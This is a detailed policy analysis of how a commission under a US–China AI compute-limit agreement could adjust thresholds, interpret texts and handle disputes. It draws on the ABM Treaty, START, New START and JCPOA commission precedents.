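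Lowering the limit solves only part of this problem. As Barnett points out, better algorithms also let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to be monitoring. If the limit started at 10²⁷ FLOP and the commissioners lowered it to match a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, it would reach 10²⁴ in a little over six years, or in less than four if the gain were sixfold. A run of that size needs so few chips that satellites would probably miss them. A good procedure for changing the limit could therefore keep it useful for some years, but not indefinitely.

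The parties could also try to slow the improvement in algorithms. A compute limit would probably not do this as a side effect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett suggests restricting some research and regularly interviewing the researchers, but admits that verifying such restrictions between states may be hard. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably also deny them access to its secret research teams.

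### Two sessions a year

Suppose an AI commission keeps to the old minimum of two sessions a year, in mid-March and mid-September. A developer starts a run at the 300 MW site on 22 March. If the run takes the estimated 135 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, it gets there on 4 August, six weeks before the commissioners meet again. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given result also falls by 42 per cent between sessions; if it grows sixfold, the compute needed falls by 59 per cent.

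More meetings would help with questions about a particular run but would help less with changing the limit. The SCC's commissioners could already meet whenever they wanted, but they were slow to agree, and took 13 months to write their first dismantling procedures. If an AI commission took that long to agree on a new limit, the compute needed for a dangerous result would have fallen by a factor of 3.3 to 7 by then.

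### Ways to move the limit

The parties could avoid most of that delay by writing the reductions into the agreement. START I did this in a simple form, lowering the limit on warheads in three dated steps to 9,150, 7,950 and 6,000. A compute limit that assumed a threefold yearly gain would fall by just under 9 per cent a month. Since no one would have to approve each reduction, neither side could block one by staying away from meetings.

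The weakness of a formula is that the parties may choose the wrong rate. If they assume a threefold gain each year and the true gain is sixfold, then after two years developers can use four times as much compute as a dangerous model needs. If the true gain is 1.8-fold, the limit is by then almost three times tighter than necessary, and companies will complain with good reason. Estimates vary so widely that each government could find a respectable one to support the rate it wanted.

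*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts ideas from the Basel III rules for banks, argues that developers would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one. This is true only if they cannot predict how it will move. Under a published schedule, a developer could start a large run the day before the threshold drops and keep it going for a year. The agreement should therefore apply the threshold in force when a run ends. Tying the threshold to measured progress would make it less predictable, but would also reward secrecy, because a developer that kept its best methods private would make progress look slower and keep the threshold higher.

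Scheduled reviews would let the commissioners correct a bad rate. Under New START, commissioners reviewed each year how many missile launches the two sides would exchange telemetry on. From the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) until 2019, they kept the number at one per side, which did little harm because the treaty did not depend on the data. But if a compute limit stayed the same whenever the commissioners disagreed, the government that preferred a looser limit could block any tightening by refusing to agree.

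The government could also demand something unrelated in return for its consent. According to the US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, Russia's parliament decided in 2000 that START II, another treaty on strategic weapons, would not take effect until the US ratified missile defence agreements reached in the SCC three years earlier. Beijing might similarly offer to accept a lower compute limit if Washington relaxed its export controls.

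The five members of the JCIC reduced one cause of delay by treating silence as consent. Under the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*, once the United States and at least one other party had signed a text, the rest had 30 days to accept it or explain their objections. A party that did neither was bound, unless a signatory had excluded the text from this procedure. An AI commission could let the experts' recommended number take effect in the same way, so that a government could still object but could not delay a change by failing to reply.

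Reviews should also cover what the rules measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request, recommends mechanisms for replacing a metric as well as changing its value. If developers started getting most of their improvements from running models for longer, no change to the training limit would capture those gains.

Emergency sessions are better suited to sudden jumps. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that matches the best American one and shows that it used a fifth of the compute. Under an urgent procedure like START I's, the commissioners could meet within weeks and agree to temporarily pause training runs above a lower compute limit while experts tested the new method. An AI agreement would have to allow such a pause explicitly. The JCIC's rules let parties observe an agreement temporarily before it entered into force,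 but only if it did not alter treaty rights and obligations. A government could abuse emergency sessions by calling one whenever a rival company made good progress, though limiting each side to perhaps two requests a year would discourage this. The limit would not discourage a government from attending a session, listening and then refusing the pause.

Rules based on tested capability still work as training becomes more efficient, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is equally dangerous however little compute went into it. However, someone has to train the model before anyone can test it. That is acceptable for a rule about release but much less so for a ban on building such a model, because, as Barnett notes, the developer may be unable to prove to another state that it has deleted every copy.

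*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cautions that scores may also depend on the test setup. A developer could therefore choose a weak setup, and two governments could argue for months about the right one. Tests also stop being useful as models learn to pass them, so the commissioners would have to keep revising these rules too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute as the main threshold, partly because tests cannot cover every risk, but accepts that regulators must be able to update the threshold quickly.

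The most workable choice is probably a compute limit that falls on schedule unless the commissioners agree otherwise. At each review they could change the assumed yearly gain within bounds set by the agreement, say between two and ten times. A worrying test result would be grounds for an emergency session. A government that blocked every decision would still face a limit that tightened each month. It might withdraw instead, but it would have to do so openly.

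### Could negotiators weaken the agreement unseen?

American conservatives raised a version of this objection to New START. Ford (2010), in *"New START" and Missile Defense*, pointed out that the BCC could change the protocol, including the part that defined the BCC's powers, and so had "the authority to define its own authority". Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's former national security adviser, called this power "troubling" and wanted the Senate to forbid its use. The Heritage Foundation's *Twelve Flaws of New START That Will Be Difficult to Fix* warned that the commission could impose new restrictions on American missile defence. Ford, however, thought such bodies were more likely to be paralysed by disagreement than to collude.

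The Senate left this power in place but added a check. At least 15 days before the BCC considered a measure to improve the treaty's viability or effectiveness, the president had to consult the chairman and senior minority member of the Foreign Relations Committee about whether the measure was really an amendment that needed the Senate's consent. The Senate gave the example of Russia building missiles launched from trains. The BCC could work out how the treaty applied to them, but if the result created rights or obligations significantly different from those for other mobile launchers, it would have to go to the Senate.

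Publishing agreements also helps. According to the State Department, BCC agreements were public unless the commission decided otherwise. But readers need to check the text, because a title can understate what an agreement changes. In October 1992 the JCIC approved a set of "corrections" to START I. Many were trivial, such as replacing one Russian word for "any" with another, but one exempted silos used for training from inspection altogether. There may have been good reasons for the exemption, and the State Department published the text. It withheld the commission's next agreement, on the coordinates of missile sites, as confidential.

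Technical changes could have larger hidden effects in an AI agreement. If the commissioners decided that an 8-bit operation counted as half an operation, the limit would still be 10²⁷ FLOP, but a developer training entirely at 8-bit precision could perform twice as many operations. The commission should therefore have to accompany every change to a counting rule with a published estimate of how much more or less training it allows. Both governments could also require legislative approval for any change that takes the limit outside the agreed bounds, whether it changes the number itself or how operations are counted.

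Legislators need some time to object to changes within the bounds, but not too much. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission update its compute threshold, originally 10²⁵ FLOP, without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member governments normally have three months to object. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls by 36 per cent in three months and by about 7 per cent in the Senate's 15 days. The shorter period would suit changes that tighten the limit. Changes that loosen it could wait the full three months, because the delay may cost companies money but does not let anyone train a more dangerous model.

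## Are a commission's agreed statements binding?

How binding a commission's agreed statement is depends mainly on whether it explains the underlying agreement or changes it, and on who had to approve it at home. Suppose the US and Chinese commissioners sign a statement that counts an 8-bit operation as half an operation. Both governments have agreed to it, so each can expect the other to apply it. But the Senate has not voted on it, an American court might refuse to enforce it against a company, and the next president might argue that it changed the agreement unlawfully.

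### Statements made with the treaty

The ABM Treaty came with a list of statements from the negotiations, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). The heads of the two delegations initialled seven agreed statements on 26 May 1972, the day the leaders signed the treaty. One of them required a country's two permitted missile defence sites to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart.

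The common understandings were less formal and mostly consisted of one side's statement and the other's reply. In January 1972 the Americans asked whether the ban on mobile missile defences covered every launcher and radar not permanently fixed in place. In April the Soviets replied that there was "a general common understanding on this matter".

The unilateral statements were American positions that Moscow had not accepted. A state can use such a statement to warn the other side what to expect, but cannot oblige it to do anything. For example, Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, said in May 1972 that the United States could have grounds to withdraw from the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. SALT II took seven years, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

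President Nixon sent these statements to the Senate with the treaty, so senators knew how the negotiators interpreted the text before the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. The Senate did not vote on the SCC's later texts.

### Where interpretation ends

Article 31(3)(a) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" about what it means or how to apply it. China has joined the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it. However, the rule also applies as customary international law, according to the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018). The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted those conclusions.

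A text signed in a compliance commission fits the rule well. Under the conclusions, it can narrow or widen the range of possible readings of a treaty, and it carries more weight if clear and specific. It need not be legally binding to count, as long as both parties know of it and accept it, so even a modest note between commissioners could help decide what the treaty requires.

Behaviour can have the same effect. Suppose China's declarations of training compute always leave out the computation used to generate practice answers, and the American commissioner says nothing for two years. Beijing could argue that Washington had accepted this reading of the agreement, because silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. The commissioner should therefore object in writing to the first declaration that leaves it out.

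A temporary practical arrangement does not count as an interpretation of a treaty. The International Law Commission's (2018) commentary cites a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation rights. The International Court of Justice declined to treat two joint ministerial communiqués as part of the legal basis for those rights, because the two states were likely to revise the arrangements in them to suit themselves. If an AI commission allows one inspection to happen a week late, it should record that the delay applies only to that inspection.

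The conclusions presume that parties who agree on a text mean to interpret their treaty rather than amend it, but they give no formula for telling the two apart. A reasonable test is whether the treaty's existing words could have the new meaning. If an AI agreement limits a "training run" to 10²⁷ FLOP without defining the term, the commissioners can decide that the computation a model uses to generate practice answers during training counts toward the limit, but they cannot interpret 10²⁷ to mean 5 × 10²⁶.

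Reporting deadlines are a harder case. Suppose each government must report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The commissioners could agree that a government "learns" of an incident when its duty officer receives a company's email. If they instead start the 24 hours when the company's security log first records an intrusion, a government could be in breach before any official knows about the incident. Starting the clock that early looks like an amendment, even if it is a good idea.

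The distinction between reinterpreting a treaty and amending it matters much more inside the United States than between the two governments. States that can agree on a new reading can also agree on an amendment, but in the United States an amendment normally has to go back to the Senate.

### Testing "in an ABM mode"

The ABM Treaty restricted tests "in an ABM mode" without defining the phrase. In April 1972, the United States unilaterally stated that the phrase would cover a radar that measured a strategic missile's re-entry, unless the radar was there for purposes such as range safety. The Soviets had not agreed to this reading, so it was of limited use when American officials complained about the SA-5 radar.

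On 1 November 1978 the two commissioners initialled a definition, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*. An ABM radar met the definition if it tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, or if it tracked one while working with another radar that was doing so. A missile that merely passed through an ordinary radar's field of view did not count. The parties dealt with the SA-5 problem separately, by promising not to use air-defence radars at test ranges to measure strategic missiles.

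Buchheim (1978) recorded in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* that the parties would use the agreed statement from the day he and his Soviet counterpart initialled it, which left no time for a Senate vote. On the whole this was reasonable, because the commissioners were defining a phrase that the treaty had left open.

The part on test ranges is more debatable. The treaty allowed ABM tests at "current or additionally agreed test ranges", and the Americans had said in 1972 that a new range would need prior agreement between the governments. Under the 1978 text, a country could start building the equipment at a new range and notify the SCC up to 30 days later. Once it had answered any questions, the range counted as "additionally agreed". The commissioners could say that both governments had agreed in advance, but a sceptical senator could have replied that they had weakened the requirement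 for consent to one of notification.

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) closed a gap in the 1978 statement. The parties had agreed not to test air defences and ABM equipment simultaneously at a test range, but an air-defence crew could still claim to be operating its radar rather than testing it. From 6 June 1985, neither side would launch strategic missiles towards a test range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air defences there were operating. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft forced a crew to switch on its equipment during a launch, its government had to tell the other side what had happened within 30 days.

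Both commissioners signed this text, and it too applied from the day of signature without a Senate vote. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that Washington announced the signing together with a second understanding, on the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement. The commissioners could still agree on technical points even though the Reagan administration had by then been publicly accusing Moscow of violations for more than a year.

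### The line between theatre and strategic missiles

The treaty restricted defences against "strategic" missiles but did not define "strategic". In 1972 the two sides counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s some theatre missiles, meant for regional wars, could fly much further, such as China's CSS-2, which had a range of 3,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the United States wanted to build defences against such missiles without breaking the treaty, while Russia feared that those defences might also stop its strategic missiles.

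Cerniello reported in 1997 that the talks had taken nearly four years. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second was exempt if its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no further than 3,500 kilometres. A second statement applied the same target limits to systems with faster interceptors and banned space-based interceptors for theatre defence. Each country would still judge for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty.

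Representatives of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed both statements in New York on 26 September 1997, but this time their signatures were not enough to bring the texts into force.

When the Clinton administration began the talks in 1993, it had called them a clarification, which would not need the Senate's consent. Many members of Congress disagreed, partly because they disliked what the administration was negotiating. Congress had already provided in the defence act for 1995 that an agreement making substantive changes to the ABM Treaty would not bind the United States without the Senate's consent, but it did not define "substantive".

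In 1996 the administration conceded that the statement on slower interceptors would be a substantive change. It then argued that a majority in each house could approve the change instead of two-thirds of the Senate. It added that Congress had arguably done so already, because an earlier defence act used the same figures for test targets. Critics replied that those figures were only part of the deal. In March 1997 the administration promised to submit the statements to the Senate.

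The statements could also enter into force only together with a memorandum naming the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. The administration said that the memorandum did not need the Senate's consent because it left the treaty's main limits unchanged. Senators required the administration to seek it anyway, by attaching a condition to their approval of changes to a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

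Russia approved the 1997 agreements in early 2000, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Clinton never sent them to the Senate. The United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001 and left six months later (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

| Text | Who signed or initialled it | Was the Senate asked? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
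| Agreed statements, 1972 | Heads of the negotiating delegations | It received them with the treaty | Applied until the treaty ended in 2002 |
| Agreed statement, 1978 | US and Soviet commissioners | No | Applied from the day of initialling until 2002 |
| Common understanding, 1985 | US and Soviet commissioners | No | Applied from the day of signature until 2002 |
| Two agreed statements, 1997 | Representatives of five states | Clinton promised to ask but did not | Never entered into force |

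The 1978 and 1997 texts were both called "agreed statements", so the name does not show whether a text needs the Senate's consent. Like the 1978 definition, the 1997 figures mostly clarified a word that the treaty had left undefined. The ban on space-based theatre defences was closer to an amendment. Administration officials argued that the treaty already banned them in practice, because any such interceptor could also hit strategic missiles. Opponents thought the United States was giving up a promising technology. But the biggest difference from 1978 was that by 1997 many members of Congress wanted to get rid of the treaty itself.

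### The reinterpretation of 1985

In October 1985, four months after the common understanding on test ranges, the Reagan administration announced its broad reading of the treaty, which would have allowed tests of laser defences in space. The Soviet Union had not agreed to it, so the reading lacked the weight that an agreed statement would have had under the Vienna Convention.

The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued, partly from the secret record of the negotiations, that Soviet negotiators had never accepted a ban on developing the newer technologies. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported him, called the treaty's text "at best ambiguous". Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the same record and the Senate's 1972 debates. In March 1987 he concluded that Nixon's officials had told senators that the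 treaty banned these systems, and that a president could not later adopt a reading the Senate had never heard.

The dispute also made it risky to ask for clearer wording. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed restricting the American programme to laboratories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, his proposal implicitly conceded that the existing treaty would not stop the programme. An AI agreement should state that proposing a clarification does not amount to admitting that the current text allows the conduct in question. Otherwise commissioners will hesitate to point out gaps.

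The Senate responded in May 1988 by attaching a condition to its approval of the INF Treaty. The United States must interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared at the time of consent, based on the text and on what the president's representatives told senators. A president who wants a different reading needs the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or an act of Congress. Reagan objected that the Senate could not change the Constitution's rules on treaties in this way, but the Senate has reaffirmed the principle when approving later treaties, including New START.

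For an AI commission, this would make the hearings almost as important as the text. Suppose the energy secretary assures senators that all computation in a training run counts towards the limit. The American commissioner could not later agree to exempt practice answers, even if the text did not mention them and China was willing. If the commissioner signed anyway, China would have a good argument that the United States was bound, because a state can rarely escape an agreement by citing its own internal rules. The American delegation should therefore include a lawyer who has read the hearings.

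### Treaty, executive agreement or political commitment

The United States can make binding international agreements without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can conclude an executive agreement on his own constitutional authority or with the approval of a majority in both houses. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents took effect on signature, and Congress approved the Interim Agreement of 1972 by joint resolution. A 1961 law requires a treaty or legislation for any commitment to limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether that law would cover a limit on private companies' training runs, but Congress would probably claim that it did.

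Under a 1990 Chinese law on treaty procedure, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, ratifies political treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes, and other important agreements. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many others. An agreement that the United States treats as an executive agreement might therefore need ratification in China. Amendments follow the same procedure as the original agreement. The Standing Committee is unlikely to defy the Communist Party leadership, so a disputed text is much more likely to be delayed or blocked in Washington.

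Governments can also make a political commitment, which neither side intends to be legally binding. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is one example. Such commitments can influence behaviour for years, as SALT II's limits did before Reagan abandoned them in 1986, but a new leader can drop one without breaking international law.

| Base | Approval in Washington | Approval in Beijing | What a commission's text could add |
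|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Standing Committee | Definitions and procedures, but no new limits unless the treaty allows them |
| Executive agreement | President alone, or a majority of both houses | State Council or Standing Committee, depending on the subject | The same, plus changes that each government has the authority to make |
| Political commitment | No vote | No ratification | Definitions, forms and deadlines with no more legal force than the commitment |

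An executive agreement would suit a duty to report incidents. The president could conclude it quickly, and the commissioners could define an incident and decide what a notice must contain. A compute limit needs a treaty or an act of Congress, and the text that legislators approve must give the commission the power to adjust the limit. The exchange of testing practices that Scott Bessent expects could remain a political commitment.

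The spoken understanding on military decisions reached in Shenzhen has no agreed wording for a commission to interpret, so the two governments would first have to write some.

None of these bases would automatically bind OpenAI or DeepSeek to a text that commissioners signed later. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the treaty's members made further decisions. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an American appeals court treated those decisions as political commitments rather than law that American courts could enforce. Congress would therefore have to authorise an agency to turn the commission's texts into domestic rules. That would take longer than signing a text in Geneva, but companies could challenge a bad rule before it took effect.

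### Unpublished texts

Secrecy makes agreed statements harder to assess. In April 2000 the terms of the 1978 statement were still classified, according to the Congressional Research Service, although American officials were using them to judge whether US missile defence tests were legal. In 1997 the five states had publicly declared that their new statement did not alter the 1978 one, but most readers could not check this because they were not allowed to see the 1978 text.

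The Pentagon can apply a secret definition to its own programmes, but neither the US nor China can easily apply one to companies. An American agency generally cannot penalise a company under a rule it was required to publish but did not, unless the company had actual notice of the rule. China's Administrative Penalty Law also bars penalties based on unpublished provisions. Officials could show a secret counting rule to the largest developers, but a smaller company might break it without knowing it existed.

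Congress has some protection against secret agreements. The State Department must send it the texts of new international agreements, including classified ones, and since 2023 the requirement has also covered significant non-binding documents. Legislators with security clearance could therefore check whether a commission's text matched what officials had told the Senate, though other legislators would have to rely on what those colleagues told them.

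A secret text is also a weaker guarantee for the other government. A new US administration could discover a secret concession, decide that its predecessor had no authority to make it, and stop applying it. Beijing could not point to a public promise, and American companies could not say that they had built data centres in reliance on one. The UN Charter also prevents a state from relying on an unregistered agreement before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice, but this is less likely to matter because Washington and Beijing would probably not take an AI dispute there.

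The parties could avoid most of these problems by separating rules from facts. The commission would publish every definition, counting rule and deadline, and keep site addresses and test results in a sealed annex. The agreement could also say that a rule takes effect only after both governments have published it in English and Chinese.

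## Can a commission serve more than two states?

An AI agreement might need more than two parties, because production of the most advanced chips depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The arms control commissions offer little guidance on working with more than two states. The JCIC had five members from 1992, but four of them had been part of the Soviet Union when it negotiated the treaty with the United States. The Joint Commission of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is a better test. Under that deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

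### Eight members and a coordinator

The members of the JCPOA's commission were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Under *Annex IV* of the agreement, each had one vote, and most decisions needed consensus. The commission met every three months, and within a week of a request from any member. Its work was confidential unless the members decided otherwise.

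The SCC mostly discussed what the two sides had already done, but the Joint Commission also had to approve some of Iran's plans in advance, such as the design of a rebuilt reactor at Arak and prototypes of new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA carried out the inspections, so delegates could argue over evidence from an outside body instead of one another's intelligence.

The EU's foreign policy chief coordinated the JCPOA Joint Commission by calling meetings, passing on documents and providing a chair. The chair could also tell the public something about a private meeting. *Chair's statement following the 25 April 2017 meeting* (JCPOA Joint Commission, 2017), issued after a meeting in Vienna, reported that Chinese and Iranian companies had signed a first contract for the work at Arak. But the EU was not a neutral chair, since it had a vote and its own sanctions to lift.

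Two working groups handled much of the detail. One reviewed sales of sensitive equipment to Iran. In the other, Iran could complain that a remaining sanction was depriving it of the promised relief, and the members had 30 working days to try to fix the problem.

### Twenty-four days to settle access

If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at a place Iran had not declared, it would first explain its concern and ask for clarification. The deal set no deadline for this stage. If Iran's answer was unconvincing, the agency could ask in writing to visit, and the deal's time limit began with that request. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* reproduces the deal's text.

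Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on a visit or on another way to resolve the concern. If they failed, the commission's members had up to seven days to advise, by consensus or by five votes out of eight, on what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to do it.

The United States, the EU and the three European states had exactly five votes between them, enough to outvote Iran, Russia and China. Access questions required no quorum, so no member could block a vote by staying away, as Russia later did with the BCC. Iran could still have refused access, but it would have been defying a decision by five members of a commission it belonged to, which is harder to dismiss than an American accusation.

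No case is publicly known to have gone through this procedure. Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of two sites for several months in 2020, but the agency had asked for access under its separate safeguards arrangements with Iran. Twenty-four days would also be a long time to wait for access to a data centre. Uranium can leave traces that inspectors find years later, whereas a company can truck out chips in a few nights and delete files in minutes.

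### Sixty-five days to restore sanctions

Any other complaint about compliance, by Iran or against it, could take the following route.

| Step | Time allowed | Ends by |
|---|---|---|
| The Joint Commission tries to resolve the complaint | 15 days | Day 15 |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 days | Day 30 |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | Day 35 |
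| The UN Security Council votes | 30 days | Day 65 |

The advisory board would have had three members, one chosen by each side and one independent, and its opinion would not have been binding. The commission and the ministers could each extend their deadline by consensus. A complaining state that was still dissatisfied at the end and itself judged the breach significant could stop keeping its commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

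The negotiators designed the last step so that Russia and China, which could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, could not veto the return of old ones. Under this procedure, which diplomats called "snapback", the Security Council had 30 days after a complaint to pass a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted. If it did not, six earlier resolutions came back into force automatically. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by making a complaint and then vetoing the resolution.

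### How the procurement channel worked

Iran still needed to buy equipment that could be useful in a weapons programme. The deal therefore required exporting states to get approval for such sales through a procurement channel.

The exporting state sent the Security Council a proposal that named the item, the seller, the buyer and the place of use, with an Iranian certificate of the item's purpose. The EU coordinator forwarded it to the seven states in the procurement working group, including Iran. They had 20 working days to respond, or 30 if one of them asked for more time. If nobody objected, the group recommended approval. The sale could then go ahead unless the Security Council voted to reject the recommendation within five working days.

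Any member could stop a sale by objecting. Two members could ask the full commission to reconsider, but it also decided by consensus, so the objector could block the sale again. After delivery, the exporting state could check how Iran was using most dual-use equipment, and the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used goods made specifically for nuclear work.

According to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel*, many officials had expected a large number of requests, but only 37 had arrived by June 2018, partly because banks were reluctant to finance the purchases. The members had approved 24 and rejected three, exporters had withdrawn seven, and three were under review. Pecsteen de Buytswerve (2019), in *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator*, gave a later count of 44 proposals from five countries. Of these, 30 succeeded, five failed and nine were withdrawn. Cases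 took 50 days on average.

The working group kept meeting long after most of its work had ended. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) records 99 meetings by May 2025, about half of them since the end of 2019. In the last six months the group met five times and had no proposals to review.

### Would it work for AI chips?

If an American company wanted to sell 20,000 AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia, the Chinese delegate could use a similar channel to ask who would use them, and the American delegate could ask the same about Huawei's sales. A 50-day review would be tolerable, since the data centre would probably take a year or more to finish. The rule that silence counts as approval would stop a government from delaying a sale by ignoring it.

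The number of sales would be harder to manage. The Iran channel handled about 11 proposals a year. If companies sold five million AI chips a year in lots of 10,000, a commission that reviewed every sale would receive 500 proposals, about 45 times as many. It would have to limit itself to exports, and perhaps to large ones, so it would not review most of the chips that American and Chinese companies use at home.

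Checking how buyers used the chips would be harder too. A vacuum pump has to be in the building where somebody is using it, but the owner of a data centre can rent its chips over the internet to a new customer every week. An inspector who found all 20,000 chips in their racks would learn nothing about those customers, so the seller would need access to rental records as well as to the building.

Commercial rivals could misuse the single veto. China could help Huawei by blocking an American sale, and the United States could help its own companies by blocking a Chinese one. The members could require any objection to cite a specific breach that the sale would make possible, and let a majority overrule objections that did not.

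American chip sales to China are the least promising use of such a channel. Trump said in November 2026 that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, according to KJZZ. Giving China a seat in the channel would not oblige him to approve sales, just as Iran's seat never guaranteed it a purchase. China would gain a deadline for an answer and perhaps a reason for any refusal. That would help a company planning a data centre, but probably not enough to persuade China to disclose the site.

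### The unpublished exemptions

On 1 September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported that the commission had secretly exempted Iran from some of the deal's limits. Citing unnamed officials, it said some low-enriched uranium in waste did not count towards Iran's 300-kilogram limit. It also said Iran could keep some shielded cells for handling radioactive material that were larger than the deal normally allowed. The State Department denied that the commission had loosened Iran's commitments, but it could not publish the decisions to support its denial without the consent of every commission member, including Iran.

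The members released a set of decisions through the IAEA that December. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* on a uranium powder plant, also now public, shows what such an exemption could look like. Enriched uranium left in the plant's equipment did not count towards the limit for up to 120 days while Iran processed it, as long as Iran diluted it to the level of natural uranium or below.

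This looks like a sensible answer to a practical problem, and it has a time limit. But for almost four months critics could describe the unpublished exemptions however they liked, and supporters had no text to quote. START I's rule that recorded results are public by default would have avoided much of this. Leaks are also harder to trace in a larger commission. When a secret leaks from a commission of two, each side knows whether it was responsible, but with eight delegations and the IAEA informed, nobody can be sure who leaked it.

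### Departure and collapse

Trump announced the US withdrawal in May 2018 and restored US sanctions without using the dispute procedure. The other seven members kept meeting, which a commission of two could not have done after losing one. But the access rule still required five votes. Without the US, the EU and the three European states had only four, so they would have needed Russia, China or Iran to join them.

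Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. Its government called this a lawful remedy for the American sanctions, citing the dispute procedure in paragraph 36. In January 2020 France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained about Iran under the same paragraph. The procedure set a 15-day deadline, but within weeks the EU coordinator announced that the members wanted more time, and the complaint never reached an advisory board.

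The complaint was still unresolved in October 2023, when the three European governments used it to justify keeping sanctions that were due to end. Iran and Russia said the Europeans had no right to do so, according to the *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024). By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. The commission did not meet in the second half of 2024.

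In August 2020 the United States, which had already left the nuclear deal, notified the Security Council of Iranian breaches and claimed the right to restore the UN sanctions through the deal's procedure. American lawyers argued that Resolution 2231 listed the United States as a participant, and that this right did not depend on staying in the deal. Most Council members, including America's European allies, replied that a state that had left was no longer a participant. *Tenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Kridelka, 2020) recounts that the Council's president found no consensus and took no action. An AI agreement could prevent this argument with one sentence stating which rights a member loses when it leaves.

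The Europeans used snapback themselves on 28 August 2025, weeks before it was due to expire. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. In 2026 the British delegate told the Council that the process had finished on 28 September 2025 and that six resolutions were back in force, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia maintains that nobody validly triggered snapback and that the sanctions expired on 18 October 2025, according to another transcript. China also says that Resolution 2231 ended that day, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Snapback got around the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but it could not make either country enforce the sanctions.

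### When every member is bound

The JCPOA's nuclear limits applied only to Iran, and only Iran had to open suspicious sites. The other members could therefore accept majority votes on access without worrying that a later vote would target their own sites. An AI agreement would probably bind every member, so the United States would have to accept votes on access to data centres in Virginia as well as in Inner Mongolia. The Security Council also stated in 2015 that the deal's provisions should not set a precedent for any other state.

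Snapback would be even harder to copy. The Security Council has no earlier AI sanctions against the United States or China to restore, and either country could veto new ones. The members could instead agree to suspend a benefit of the agreement, such as chip sales. But that threat would work mainly against China, which buys American chips, and China would be unlikely to accept a penalty that only the United States could impose.

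Consensus would avoid these problems, but it gets harder to reach as a group grows. If each member had an independent one-in-ten chance of objecting to a proposal, a group of two would pass 81 per cent of proposals and a group of eight only 43 per cent (0.9⁸). Governments coordinate their positions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Majority voting favors the side with more allies on the commission. Suppose the members were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and five votes could order an inspection. The United States and its allies in Europe and Asia would have six. China would be worse off than Iran was, because Iran had two sympathetic members on its commission. US allies do not always vote with the United States, as they showed in August 2020, but China would be unlikely to accept inspections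 on that basis.

The members could instead use votes to keep a dispute moving. Five votes might be enough to call a meeting, require a written answer by a certain date, send a technical question to experts, or publish that a question had gone unanswered for 60 days. No government could then keep a complaint off the agenda by staying away or not responding. An inspection would still need the host's consent, and any change in the limits would need agreement from both Washington and Beijing.

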